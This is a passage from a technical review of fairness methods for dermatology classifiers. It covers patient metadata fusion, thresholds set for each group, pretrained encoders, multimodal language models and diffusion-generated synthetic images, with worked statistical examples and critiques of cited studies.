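The comparison in step 6 should count the patients whose results change. Suppose the test set includes 100 cancers from the worst-served group. A new method finds 12 that standard training missed, but misses 6 that standard training found. Sensitivity rises by 6 points, with a 95% interval of about −2 to 14 points. Under this protocol, the developer would not adopt the method without more patients. Repeating training with more random seeds would show whether the result depends on the training run, but would not reduce the uncertainty from having only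 100 cancers.

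## Giving the model age and sex, and setting thresholds by group

Many of the training methods above are designed to weaken the link between a patient's group and the classifier's prediction. Developers can instead use age, sex or skin tone explicitly, either by giving it to the model as an input or by applying a different threshold or model to each group.

### Joining patient data to the image

The simplest way to give a model age and sex is to append numbers representing them to those that describe the image. *Interpretable multimodal fusion for skin lesion classification using dermoscopic images* (Sonuç, Saihood and colleagues, 2026) appends 32 numbers computed from age, sex and body site to the 768 that describe the image. The final layers learn from all 800 and can use the patient data in any way that reduces the training error.

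A gate gives the image a more protected role. The network in *Masked Privileged-Information Distillation for Multimodal Skin Lesion Classification Under Missing Clinical Metadata* (2026) computes:

combined features = image features + g × patient features

The network sets g between 0 and 1 for each patient. When g is 0, the diagnosis depends only on the image. The image features always reach the classifier unchanged, but a misleading correction can still change the diagnosis.

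*PRISM* (Bouzon, da Rocha and colleagues, 2026) uses Bayes' rule instead. It takes initial probabilities from an image network, then updates them with one item of patient data at a time. For age, it fits a bell curve to the ages of the patients with each condition. Suppose melanoma patients are 60 on average and patients with harmless moles are 35, both with a standard deviation of 15 years. If the network gives a photograph a 60% probability of melanoma and 40% of a mole, the updated probability of melanoma is 18% for a patient aged 30 and 86% for one aged 60. A doctor can see how much each item changed the probabilities.

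The updates assume that the items are independent among patients with the same condition. They rarely are, which makes the probabilities too extreme, so Bouzon and colleagues recalibrate them after each step. A separate update for age also counts some of the same evidence twice, because images already contain information about age. Raumanns and colleagues could predict age moderately well from dermoscopic images.

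### The same image at two ages

Age helps mainly because diseases are more common at some ages than at others. Bayes' rule shows the effect most simply in odds, where a probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p):

odds after the image = odds before the image × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often an image like this one occurs with melanoma than with a harmless mole. In this invented example, the clinic takes a biopsy when the probability of melanoma is at least 10%.

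| | Patient aged 25 | Patient aged 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of melanoma before the image | 0.5% | 5% |
| Likelihood ratio of the image | 10 | 10 |
| Probability after the image | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| Likelihood ratio needed for a biopsy | 22 | 2.1 |

Only the older patient gets a biopsy. Suppose 90% of melanomas have a likelihood ratio of at least 2.1, the threshold for older patients, but only 60% reach 22, the threshold for younger ones. Sensitivity is then 90% in older patients and 60% in younger ones, even though the model's probabilities are correct at both ages.

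Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad each kind of error is. If one missed melanoma is as bad as M unnecessary biopsies, the best threshold is 1/(1 + M). The 10% threshold corresponds to M = 9. A 25-year-old has more years of life to lose, so a clinic might set M at 24 for young patients. Their threshold would then be 4%, and the younger patient in the example would get a biopsy too.

The risk is greater when the training data give the wrong prior probability. If a dataset has almost no melanomas in patients under 30, the model can learn that youth practically rules out melanoma, and it may miss one in a young patient even when the image looks typical of melanoma. Hospital identity can mislead a model in a similar way. *Automated triage of cancer-suspicious skin lesions with 3D total-body photography* describes a 2024 competition that supplied the hospital along with age, sex and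 body site. A model could learn which hospitals see more cancer, which would not help at a new hospital.

Average accuracy would hardly reveal whether a classifier misses melanomas in young patients because of their age. Liu and colleagues shuffled each item of patient data among the test cases to see how much their classifier depended on it. Shuffling the most important item, the type of complaint, reduced top-1 accuracy by only 1.2% on average. But only 22 of the 3,756 test cases were melanomas, so missing all of them would have lowered accuracy by just 0.6 points. A more direct check is to keep each young melanoma patient's image, change the recorded age to 70, and count how many diagnoses change.

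### What patient data add to accuracy

In an early test of 45 items, Liu and colleagues found a gain of 4 to 5%. Most newer tests also show gains, but few isolate the effect of age and sex. *Geometry-Aware Superpixel Graph Transformer with Metadata for Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) reports improvements of 3 to 5 points on four datasets, including the smartphone photographs of PAD-UFES-20.

| Source | Images | Patient data | Measure | Image only | With patient data |
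|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Explainable Skin Cancer Classification* | HAM10000 | Age, sex, site | Accuracy | 91.2% | 93.5% |
| *Towards Explainable Skin Cancer Classification* | ISIC 2019 | Age, sex, site | Accuracy | 87.1% | 88.6% |
| *Multimodal Skin Lesion Classification with Swin Transformer and Clinical Metadata Fusion* | Dermoscopic | Age, sex, site | Accuracy | 88.6% | 92.6% |
| *Geometry-Aware Superpixel Graph Transformer* | PAD-UFES-20 | Several items | Accuracy | 92.1% | 97.2% |
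| Bouzon and colleagues | PAD-UFES-20 | Age and nine others, not sex | Balanced accuracy | 67.7% | 77.2% |
| *JI-ADF* | MILK10k pairs | Several items | Sensitivity | 46.4% | 53.6% |

In the Swin Transformer study, patient data alone gave an accuracy of only 11%, so they helped mainly by separating conditions that look alike. In JI-ADF, sensitivity rose while AUC stayed at 0.866. *Advancing skin cancer detection through deep learning and fusion of patient metadata* reports that the model instead improved on benign lesions, classifying 74% correctly, up from 63%. Cancer detection was already above 99% and did not change.

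The largest gain in the table needs the most caution. Bouzon and colleagues' ten items include whether the lesion had grown, bled or hurt, which doctors also use as warning signs. Sensitivity for melanoma rose from 0.75 to 0.90, but PAD-UFES-20 has only 52 melanoma images, so the improvement amounts to about eight of them. Missing answers may also have contributed. *PRIMA* (2026) reports that cancer history is missing for 37.65% of the dataset's lesions, the same share as for sex. None of the lesions with sex missing is a cancer, so if the same records lack both items, a missing answer about cancer history also suggests that the lesion is not cancer. Bouzon and colleagues skip missing answers, but they estimate how common each answer is within a condition. If those estimates count incomplete records in the total, simply having a recorded answer could count as evidence of cancer.

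Gains from adding patient data can also shrink on new images. *Multimodal deep learning ensemble framework for skin cancer detection* describes an ISIC 2019 competition entry by Nils Gessert that improved slightly when given age, sex and lesion site, but improved less on the official test set than in cross-validation.

General-purpose AI models do not benefit reliably from patient data either. Dolphin and Knowles (2026), in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, gave three low- to mid-priced models 78 cases from SCIN, with and without details such as age, sex, skin type and symptoms. They counted how often a model's first diagnosis was also listed by at least one of two dermatologists. With the patient data, this share rose from 43% to 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and fell from 55% to 51% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview. These are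 changes of about five and four cases, so chance could explain them. But Claude improved on all four of the study's measures and Gemini got worse on all four, which is a reason to test each model with and without the data.

### When age or sex is missing

A model that always received age in training may fail without it. Bouzon and colleagues withheld the patient data from several trained models, then restored them one item at a time. Their own method skips missing items, so it never did worse than the image network alone. Some competing methods did worse than that network. Age was complete in the training data, so those methods had never been trained on the code for a missing age.

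Liu and colleagues prepared the model for missing patient data by randomly marking some of the data as unknown during training. They also trained a version on images alone, which was slightly more accurate than the full model when the full model was given no patient data. A clinic that lets patients decline to give their age or sex therefore needs either an image-only model or a model that developers have tested with that information missing.

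### Setting a threshold for each group

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and choose a threshold for each group. To reach a target sensitivity of 85%, they would:

1. Take validation patients from the group who have cancer, and sort their scores from highest to lowest.
2. Multiply the number of patients by the target. With 20 patients, this gives 17.
3. Set the threshold at the 17th highest score, so that the classifier catches 17 of the 20 cancers.
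4. Count the false alarms at this threshold among patients without cancer.
5. Repeat for each group, and measure the results on separate test patients.

Setting a separate threshold for each group can equalise sensitivity, but the false positive rates will usually still differ. If the scores separate cancers from harmless lesions less well in women, women will have more unnecessary biopsies than men at the same sensitivity.

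The method is also unreliable in small groups. If a group has only 20 cancer patients in the validation set, setting the threshold at the 17th highest of their scores gives a sensitivity of 85% in validation. Twenty random scores divide the group's future cancer patients into 21 parts that are equal on average, and 17 of these parts lie above the threshold, so the expected sensitivity in new patients is 17/21, or 81%. The true sensitivity follows a Beta(17, 4) distribution with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and it has a 90% chance of lying between 66% and 93%.

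With 200 cancers and a threshold that catches 170, the expected sensitivity is 84.6%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. A developer with only 20 cancers could set the threshold at the 18th highest of their scores, which raises the expected sensitivity to 86% but causes more false alarms. This removes the bias but leaves nearly all of the uncertainty. A shared threshold may be safer if it gives the small group a similar result, because it is based on more patients.

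### Thresholds by skin type for psoriasis

*Fitzpatrick Thresholding for Skin Image Segmentation* (Stothers, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests group thresholds on a different task, outlining psoriasis in photographs. The size of the affected area helps doctors choose a treatment, and some insurers require a minimum area before they pay for stronger drugs. The network gives each pixel a probability of being diseased, and pixels above the threshold are counted as part of the affected area.

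The researchers collected 754 images of 631 patients and trained three networks without skin type labels. They then chose a single threshold for everyone and a separate one for each Fitzpatrick type. They scored the outlines with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by the sum of the two areas. If the true area is 100 pixels and the network marks 60, of which 50 are correct, Dice is (2 × 50) / (100 + 60) ≈ 0.63.

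| Network | Type VI, shared threshold | Type VI, own threshold | Largest loss in another type |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 0.475 | 0.590 | Type IV: 0.691 to 0.657 |
| ResU-Net | 0.556 | 0.656 | Type V: 0.593 to 0.561 |
| SETR-small | 0.535 | 0.594 | Type IV: 0.597 to 0.575 |

The gains for type VI are large, but the dataset has only 16 images of this type. About five were used to set the threshold and about six to test it. All three networks improved, but on the same few images, which is weaker evidence than three separate tests would be. The losses in types IV and V show that thresholds tuned on a few dozen images can make results worse.

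Type VI had the worst results only with U-Net. With SETR-small, type V did worst, and the separate threshold lowered its Dice from 0.449 to 0.442. Stothers and colleagues also argue that software can now label skin type cheaply and accurately. This is doubtful, because even the majority vote of human annotators often disagrees with the type a dermatologist assigns from the patient's own answers.

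### A separate model for each group

A separate model can learn how disease looks in one group, but it has fewer images to learn from. *Rethinking fairness in medical imaging* (Xu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports both effects in Fitzpatrick17k. On light skin (types I to III), a model trained on types I to IV had 2.1% better accuracy than one trained on all six types. On dark skin, a model trained only on dark skin did worse than one trained only on light skin, probably because it had far fewer training images.

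Their method, SPARE, trains each group's model on everyone's images but gives more weight to the most useful ones:

1. Train a diagnosis model for the target group and a second model that predicts which group an image comes from.
2. For each image, find the smallest change to the pixels that alters the diagnosis, and call its size d₁. Images with a small d₁ are hard cases, which can teach the model more.
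3. Find the smallest change that makes the second model assign the image to the target group, and call its size d₂. It is 0 if the model already does so.
4. Give the image a weight of exp(−(d₁ + d₂)/2), and train the group's final model with these weights.

An image with d₁ = 0.2 and d₂ = 0 gets a weight of 0.90. If d₂ is 1.0 instead, the weight falls to 0.55.

The table shows F1, averaged over three runs.

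| Training | ISIC 2019, younger | ISIC 2019, older | Fitzpatrick17k, light | Fitzpatrick17k, dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 0.743 | 0.758 | 0.449 | 0.490 |
| A model per group, own images only | 0.749 | 0.762 | 0.453 | 0.492 |
| SPARE, about half the layers shared | 0.771 | 0.785 | 0.479 | 0.517 |
| SPARE, fully separate models | 0.780 | 0.796 | 0.488 | 0.517 |

Every group improved, so this is not levelling down. Training separate models added little by itself, and most of the gain came from weighting the other group's images. But the experiments used the uncleaned version of Fitzpatrick17k, so duplicates may have inflated the results. The results also depend on the clinic knowing each patient's group, because a wrong label would send the patient to the wrong model.

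Grouping patients by age requires a cut-off. If it is set at 60, the model's answer for a patient could change on a birthday even though the lesion has not. Raumanns and colleagues point out that such boundaries need not match any biological change. Giving the model age in years avoids a sudden change in the answer at the cut-off. *Fair Distillation* (2024) instead trains a model for each group, then trains a single shared model to reproduce their outputs.

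### Should patients be treated differently by group?

The main argument for giving the model age and sex is that they can make it more accurate, and doctors already consider age when they judge a mole. Xu, Duan and colleagues argue that fairness should mean the best achievable performance in every group, even if gaps remain. In *Exploring Positive-Sum Fairness in Medical AI*, giving race to a medical imaging model raised overall performance but widened the gaps between groups. A wider gap does direct harm only if a group gets worse, so the developer has to report performance for each group separately.

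One objection is that recorded disease rates partly reflect past care. If doctors have missed melanomas in patients with dark skin, the recorded rates are too low, and a model trained on them will miss more melanomas in these patients. This objection is stronger for skin tone than for age. It is weaker when a threshold corrects a measured error, as in the psoriasis study, than when the threshold is based on recorded prevalence.

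Patients may also object if a model uses an attribute they gave for another purpose. If a model more readily suggests a sexually transmitted infection in young men, some will receive a stigmatising suggestion because of their age and sex. Clinics can tell patients which attributes affect the result, offer an image-only assessment, and show the doctor the probability with and without the attribute.

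### Anti-discrimination law

In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 federal rule applies this ban to software that supports decisions about patients. The rule does not ban using these characteristics as inputs, but clinics must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use them and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The government issued earlier versions in 2016 and 2020, so clinics should check which text is in force.

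European Union law treats sex, race and age differently. Directive 2004/113 bans sex discrimination in access to services, but its preamble states that differences in healthcare that result from physical differences between men and women are not discrimination. Directive 2000/43 bans racial and ethnic discrimination in healthcare and has no similar passage. It could apply to a threshold based on skin tone, because skin tone is closely linked to ethnic origin. The EU's main directive on age discrimination, 2000/78, covers employment but not healthcare, so national law matters more for age.

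*Addressing fairness in artificial intelligence for medical imaging* warns that deliberately making predictions worse for one group creates ethical and legal problems, because it gives patients different standards of care. Each difference in how groups are treated should therefore have a clinical reason, and a smaller fairness gap may not be enough to justify it. A threshold that finds more cancers in a badly served group is easier to defend than one that closes the gap by missing more cancers in another group.

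## Making up for missing images: pretrained models and synthetic images

Reweighting and threshold adjustment use only the images a clinic already has. If only a handful show psoriasis in older men, these methods cannot supply more. Developers can also start from a network pretrained on a large outside collection or add synthetic images from a generative model. Either way, most of what the classifier learns about a scarce subgroup comes from other patients, so both options work best when the disease looks similar in everyone.

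### Adapting a pretrained network

In *A Multimodal Vision Foundation Model for Clinical Dermatology*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2024) pretrained PanDerm on 2.1 million images from 11 sources. The images include whole-body photographs, close-up photographs, dermoscopic images and microscope slides. During pretraining, the network learns to predict the features of a hidden part of each unlabelled image from the rest. This teaches it regularities of skin, such as how the border of a lesion usually continues.

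A developer can adapt such a network in two ways. Fine-tuning retrains the whole network, as Esteva and colleagues did. Linear probing leaves the encoder unchanged and trains only a new last layer. With 1,024 features per image and seven conditions, that layer has 7 × 1,025 = 7,175 adjustable numbers, compared with about 300 million in an encoder of PanDerm's size, so a small labelled dataset can be enough to train it. Yan and colleagues found that linear probing worked about as well as fine-tuning, and that PanDerm matched other pretrained models with 10% to 30% of the labelled images.

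These savings are averages over all patients. Ten labelled images of a condition on dark skin may not replace 100, because the encoder may have learned from few such patients.

*DermINO* reports that its own pretrained model has stable accuracy across all six Fitzpatrick types and both sexes. PanDerm also did relatively well on types III and IV in that comparison, although *DermINO* reports that PanDerm's training images came from neither Asian nor darker-skinned populations. PanDerm's result is weak evidence about the darkest skin, because types III and IV are in the middle of the scale. The analysis does not cover age or rare diseases.

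### LesionTABE: a dermatology encoder with adversarial training

*LesionTABE* tests whether LesionCLIP, a dermatology encoder, narrows skin-tone gaps, both alone and with TABE (Turning a Blind Eye), an adversarial training method that targets skin tone. LesionCLIP was trained on 438,000 pairs of ISIC images and AI-written reports. The comparison model is a ResNet-152 pretrained on everyday photographs.

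They trained every version on Fitzpatrick17k, with five different data splits. They then tested the versions on detecting cancer in PAD-UFES-20 and on telling eczema from psoriasis in SCIN. The table shows EOM for cancer and PQD for the two rashes. Both scores compare the worst-served skin type with the best-served one, and a score of 1 means they are served equally well.

| Encoder and training | Cancer, Fitzpatrick17k | Cancer, PAD-UFES-20 | Rashes, Fitzpatrick17k | Rashes, SCIN |
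|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, standard | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| LesionCLIP, standard | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| ResNet-152 with TABE | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| LesionCLIP with TABE (LesionTABE) | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.80 |

LesionTABE scored better than the standard ResNet-152 on both outside datasets, where its balanced accuracy was 71.8% for cancer and 62.8% for rashes, relative gains of 5% and 8%. Changing only the encoder produced a third to a half of the fairness gains on the outside data but lowered both scores on Fitzpatrick17k, so pretraining alone did not reliably narrow the gap. LesionTABE also scored lower than the standard model for rashes on Fitzpatrick17k, although that result varied widely between splits (standard deviation 0.34).

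The outside tests provide little evidence about performance on dark skin. PAD-UFES-20 has five malignant lesions on type V skin and one on type VI. If each type counts as its own group, sensitivity for type VI is either 0 or 1. Missing that lesion would limit EOM to 0.5, however well the classifier did on the other 1,211 images. The rash result has another weakness, because guessing between two conditions gives a balanced accuracy of 50%. *LesionTABE* compares its accuracy favourably with the 42% it cites for general practitioners, but those doctors choose among many diagnoses, not two.

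### Chatbots and other language models that read images

Multimodal language models answer questions about images as well as text. In *Evaluating Sex and Age Biases in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wan, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4 and the open model LLaVA-1.6 to identify melanomas, moles and benign keratosis-like lesions in about 10,000 dermoscopic images. ChatGPT-4 did 3% better than older image networks and LLaVA-1.6 did 23% better, but both did worse than Swin-B, a more advanced image network.

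Wan and colleagues found no sex or age bias in ChatGPT-4. LLaVA-1.6 showed some bias by sex, and Swin-B was biased when identifying moles. A small gap between groups is less reassuring when the model is less accurate. Both language models are several generations old, and the study did not cover skin tone.

Results by skin tone are less favourable. *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) tested several models on the ten most common disease categories in Fitzpatrick17k. Two medical models, MedGemma 1.5 and LLaVA-Med, performed worst on skin type VI, scoring 28.1% and 9.8% respectively. Guessing would give 10% if the ten categories were equally common. The paper's own model, SkinGPT-R1, did better in its worst group.

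A ratio of accuracies can hide such poor performance. *DermoGPT* uses four-choice questions about DDI images and divides the lowest accuracy for any skin type by the highest, but it also reports the accuracy for each group.

Few tests of 2026 models are enough to answer the question. For example, the comparison of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview on SCIN had only 78 cases, too few to divide into subgroups.

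### How a diffusion model makes an image

Most recent work on synthetic skin images uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. In training, the developer mixes a real image x₀ with random noise ε:

xₜ = √aₜ × x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) × ε

The number aₜ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last, so the picture gradually disappears. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.8, aₜ is 0.25 and the noise is −1. The noisy value is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.87 = −0.47. The network must predict the noise, −1, from this value and the surrounding pixels. Training minimises the average squared difference between the predicted and true noise.

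To make a new image, the developer starts with pure noise and lets the network remove a little of it at a time, often over hundreds of steps. A conditional diffusion model also receives a code c for the desired content, such as "melanoma, male". Training images without labels get a code of all zeros, so the model can still learn from them what skin looks like.

A technique called guidance strengthens the effect of the code:

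prediction used = prediction without c + w × (prediction with c − prediction without c)

If the two predictions are 0.2 and 0.3 and w is 4, the model uses 0.6. A larger w gives more typical examples of the condition but less variety.

### The sampling rule of Ktena and colleagues

Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, used a diffusion model to fill in underrepresented groups. A preprint with the same title by Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2023) gives more detail on the data. Their rule for choosing what to generate keeps the real frequency of each condition but makes every value of the sensitive attribute equally common:

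share of synthetic images with condition y and attribute a = P(y) × 1/K

K is the number of values the attribute can take. If eczema makes up 20% of the real cases and melanoma 0.3%, then 100,000 synthetic images include, for each sex, 10,000 of eczema and 150 of melanoma.

The classifier then trains on both kinds of image and minimises:

α × average loss on real images + (1 − α) × average loss on synthetic images

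For skin images, the best α on the validation data was 0.25. In one experiment, the labelled training data had 8,972 women and 115 men, so men made up 1.3% of the real images. Their share of the mixture was 0.25 × 1.3% + 0.75 × 50% = 38%.

Because the rule makes men and women equally common within every condition, the synthetic images do not reflect any real difference in risk between them. Equal numbers also do not guarantee equal performance, as Shah and colleagues found when they trained on real images balanced by skin type.

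For dermatology, the researchers changed the rule and left out synthetic images of the four most common conditions. In the preprint, this both improved accuracy and narrowed the sex gap in most settings, and it usually helped more than giving extra weight to real images from small groups. Most of the benefit of synthetic images therefore seems to come from the less common conditions.

### Tests in the United States, Australia and Colombia

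Ktena and colleagues took their labelled images from 16,530 cases in a remote dermatology service in Hawaii and California. Their classifier distinguished 27 conditions. They tested it on 1,349 other images from the same source, on 6,639 Australian images that mostly showed high-risk conditions, and on images from Colombia. Their main measure was sensitivity for three skin cancers: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma.

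To simulate a shortage, the researchers removed most of the men from the training data, leaving about 1,000 in one version and about 100 in another. In the version with about 100 men, adding synthetic images raised high-risk sensitivity by 27.3% on the US images and by 63.5% on the Australian ones. It also shrank the gap between men and women 7.5-fold on the Australian images. Oversampling the real images of men narrowed the gap only slightly. RandAugment, the image augmentation method that did best in a later comparison of fairness methods, raised sensitivity on the US images but widened the sex gap on the Australian ones.

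Several features of the design make these results credible. The researchers chose most settings to suit the standard model and reused them for the other methods, which should favour the standard model. They trained each version five times. The Australian test set had more men than women (3,486 and 3,153), so the group scarce in training was well represented in the test.

The size of the improvement is harder to judge. A relative rise of 63.5% could mean going from 20% to 33% or from 50% to 82%. The two versions of the paper also give the same percentages for different sets of diseases, since only the preprint by Ktena and colleagues counts urticaria (hives) as a fourth high-risk condition.

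The Australian and Colombian tests were not completely independent of training, because the generator learned from unlabelled images from both places. To do the same for a new clinic, a developer would first need images from it. Such images were not essential in a parallel experiment on chest X-rays. The generator had none from the outside test set, yet average AUC there rose by 5.2% and the sex gap fell by 44.6%.

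Three dermatologists each rated 488 synthetic images of eight conditions. They considered only half the images good enough for a diagnosis. Their first diagnosis matched the intended condition in 56% of cases, similar to the 54% that dermatologists achieved on a comparison set of real images. The best skin classifier still needed real images in its training data, one for every three synthetic ones, whereas the best chest X-ray classifier was trained on synthetic images alone.

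### cgDDI: from 656 images to 266,136

Ktena and colleagues had thousands of labelled cases. Carrión and Norouzi (2026), in *Controllable Generation of Diverse Dermatological Imagery for Fair and Efficient Malignancy Classification*, started from the 656 images in DDI. Their method, cgDDI, makes three kinds of image:

1. Erase the lesion from a photograph and let a diffusion model fill the hole with healthy skin. After a manual check, this gave 309 images.
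2. Cut out a real lesion and paste it onto the healthy images. This gave 80,427 images and works even for a disease with a single example.
3. Adapt a pretrained diffusion model to each disease, then generate the disease on light, medium and dark skin. With 309 healthy images, 40 diseases, three skin tones and five attempts each, this gave 185,400 images.

DreamBooth, the method used in the Bologna study, also adapts a pretrained generator to a few examples. Carrión and Norouzi consider about ten real images enough for their third step, but only 13 diseases in DDI have more than ten.

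They used five-fold cross-validation to test how well a classifier could separate malignant from benign lesions. Each fold had 131 real test images, including 41 of dark skin (types V and VI).

| Training images | Accuracy, all | Light skin | Medium skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real DDI images | 82.4% | 83.3% | 74.6% | 89.7% |
| Healthy and pasted | 81.2% | 82.1% | 78.4% | 82.9% |
| Generated diseases | 84.7% | 86.3% | 82.5% | 85.2% |
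| All synthetic images | 86.4% | 88.9% | 84.1% | 86.0% |

Fine-tuning on real images after training on synthetic ones raised overall accuracy to 90.9%, compared with 87.4% for the best earlier method. EOM rose from 69.6% to 86.6%. Calling every lesion benign would give an accuracy of 74%, so overall accuracy is a weak measure of how many cancers the classifier finds.

Training only on synthetic images mainly helped patients with light and medium skin. On dark skin, accuracy was 3.7 points lower than with real images, a difference of one or two images per fold. There is even less evidence on rare diseases. The classifier correctly identified five of six test images of diseases with only one or two examples in DDI (95% interval 44% to 97%).

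In the tests on a second dataset, a few images could change the result considerably. Carrión and Norouzi report that synthetic images made from DDI raised accuracy on expert-checked Fitzpatrick17k images by 13.9 percentage points. They describe a test set of 55 images, but the published percentages fit a set of 43, with 15 images of light skin, 17 of medium and 11 of dark.

| Training on DDI, testing on Fitzpatrick17k | Light, correct of 15 | Medium, correct of 17 | Dark, correct of 11 |
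|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Synthetic images | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Synthetic, then real images | 11 | 13 | 6 |

The 13.9-point difference corresponds to six images, none of which show dark skin. In the opposite direction, from Fitzpatrick17k to DDI, synthetic images lowered accuracy from 79.6% to 74.3%, and from 87.5% to 82.5% on images of dark skin.

Information from the test photographs may also have leaked into training. The researchers excluded synthetic images based on a test photograph, but they do not describe training a separate generator for each fold. A generator trained on a test photograph can reproduce that photograph's features in other images. No dermatologist reviewed the synthetic images.

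### Which patients the generator learned from

Shabu, Ansari and Aslam (2026), in *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias*, tried to add images of dark skin to a set of 17,728 dermoscopic images from ISIC. They estimated skin tone with ITA, selected 1,407 images as types V and VI, and adapted a pretrained diffusion model to them. The model produced 808 synthetic images.

The selection is doubtful, as it contains 55 images of type V and 1,352 of type VI, an unlikely ratio in a collection dominated by light skin. The researchers used the version of the ITA formula that can classify bluish images of light skin as very dark. Some of the "dark" images may therefore show light skin in unusual lighting, in which case the generator would have learned to produce more such images.

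Adding the synthetic images raised validation accuracy from 85.5% to 92.1%, but AUC fell from 0.977 to 0.948. The two models had different validation sets, and the second set included synthetic images, so neither change shows how the classifier would perform on real patients. Shabu and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend a test on real images only. They also tested lesion-outlining software, using only real images, and its Dice coefficient rose from 0.88 to 0.90.

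Neither test shows a fairer cancer classifier. The study gives no results by skin tone, and its classifier separated lesions of pigment cells from all others, which puts melanomas and harmless moles in the same class.

### Synthetic images as test cases

Generated images could also represent groups missing from a test set. In *Towards Facilitated Fairness Assessment of AI-based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, Watanabe, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model on about 500,000 ISIC images. They used it to generate 850 melanoma images for each of 96 combinations of two sexes, eight age bands and six skin types, or 81,600 in total. They then ran three public melanoma classifiers on these images and on real melanoma images from MILK10k.

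The table shows the difference in sensitivity between the best-served and worst-served groups, in percentage points.

| Classifier | Attribute | Gap, real images | Best and worst, real | Gap, synthetic images | Best and worst, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGuide | Sex | 6.2 | Men, women | 1.1 | Men, women |
| MelaNet | Sex | 8.8 | Men, women | 1.2 | Men, women |
| SkinLesionDensenet | Sex | 15.7 | Women, men | 9.9 | Women, men |
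| DeepGuide | Skin type | 17.3 | II, I | 3.3 | III, IV |
| MelaNet | Skin type | 34.0 | I, V | 13.2 | VI, IV |
| SkinLesionDensenet | Skin type | 14.8 | III, I | 13.1 | VI, IV |

Watanabe and colleagues conclude that real and synthetic images show similar patterns. For sex, the direction of the gap matched in all three classifiers, although every gap was smaller on the synthetic images. For skin type, both the best-served and the worst-served type differed between real and synthetic images for every classifier. All three classifiers did worst on synthetic images of type IV skin, which may reflect a problem with those images rather than a shared weakness in the classifiers.

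The results on real images are also imprecise. Their percentages are consistent with only 16 melanomas on type I skin and 23 on type V. MelaNet's sensitivity of 69% on type I, for example, would then have a 95% interval of 44% to 86%. A disagreement between the two test sets does not show which is wrong.

Image quality depended on how much training data each age group had. The researchers measured it with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when the features of generated and real images are more alike. The FID was 25.7 for age 60, which made up 12.5% of the training data, and 40.6 for age 10, which made up 0.35%. The generated skin did not get steadily darker from type I to type VI. Neither did the skin in the real MILK10k images, so the generator may have reproduced a weakness of skin type labels.

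### What an image can prove about a group with few real patients

Each skin type in this synthetic test set has 13,600 images, enough to measure sensitivity on generated images to within about one percentage point. This precision does not extend to real patients. If the generator learned how melanoma looks on type VI skin from five people, generating more images adds no information about how it looks on anyone else.

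A generator can still draw on images of other patients, by combining what it learned about a disease on light skin with what it learned about dark skin from other diseases. Statistical methods that use data from larger subgroups to improve an estimate for a small one work similarly, and both approaches fail when the small subgroup differs from the larger ones. Suppose the training data include 1,000 images of eczema on light skin and 200 of moles on dark skin, but none of eczema on dark skin. The generator may then produce red patches on a brown background, although eczema on dark skin often looks purple or grey. A classifier trained on these images would learn the wrong colour for eczema on dark skin, and a test set from the same generator would not reveal the mistake.

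A generator may have very few labelled images of dark skin to learn from. In the study by Ktena and colleagues, the version of the training data with the mildest shortage had 103 labelled images of type V and 4 of type VI, and the next version had 12 of type V and none of type VI. Synthetic images maintained or improved fairness by skin tone on the US test set, but that set had only 20 images of type VI. In the Australian data, 6,307 of 6,639 images had no recorded skin type and none of the others were of type V or VI, so the large gains in the sex experiment are not evidence about dark skin.

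The shortage is worse for rare diseases. The full training set had fewer than 50 melanomas, and experts were highly confident about only five. If melanoma was equally common in both sexes, the 115 men in the reduced dataset would have included less than one case on average. The generator must have learned about melanoma in men mostly from images of women and from unlabelled images.

In the sex experiment, the researchers removed real images of men, generated replacements and tested the classifier on real images of other men. A developer could check a generator the same way on a cell with plenty of patients, such as psoriasis on type III skin. If synthetic replacements do not help there, they are unlikely to help with psoriasis on type VI skin. Success would be encouraging but not conclusive, because redness is easier to see on type III skin.

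The developer should train the generator only on training patients and keep synthetic images out of the final test. The report should give the number of real patients for each combination of condition and demographic group, and dermatologists should rate the synthetic images separately for each subgroup. A performance gap between subgroups that appears only in synthetic images can still help a clinic decide which patients to recruit next.

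## A worked case: 273 children at a hospital in Bologna

AEQUITAS, an EU-funded project on fairness in AI, tried to correct a shortage of dark-skinned patients in photographs from the Sant'Orsola hospital in Bologna. Its researchers added synthetic images to the training data, and several fairness measures improved. But images of the same child were in both the training and test data, which casts doubt on every result.

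### The photographs

*Addressing Bias and Data Scarcity in AI-Based Skin Disease Diagnosis* (Bellatreccia, Zama and colleagues, 2025) describes about 8,000 phone and camera images of 273 children who came to the hospital's emergency department or dermatology clinic between 2010 and 2020. The images cover nine conditions: five kinds of exanthema (widespread rash), hives, lice, scabies and chickenpox. A later review, *Toward Child-Centred Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Emergency Medicine* (2026), confirms the need for a deep learning tool for skin disease in pediatric emergency departments, as it found none that researchers had validated.

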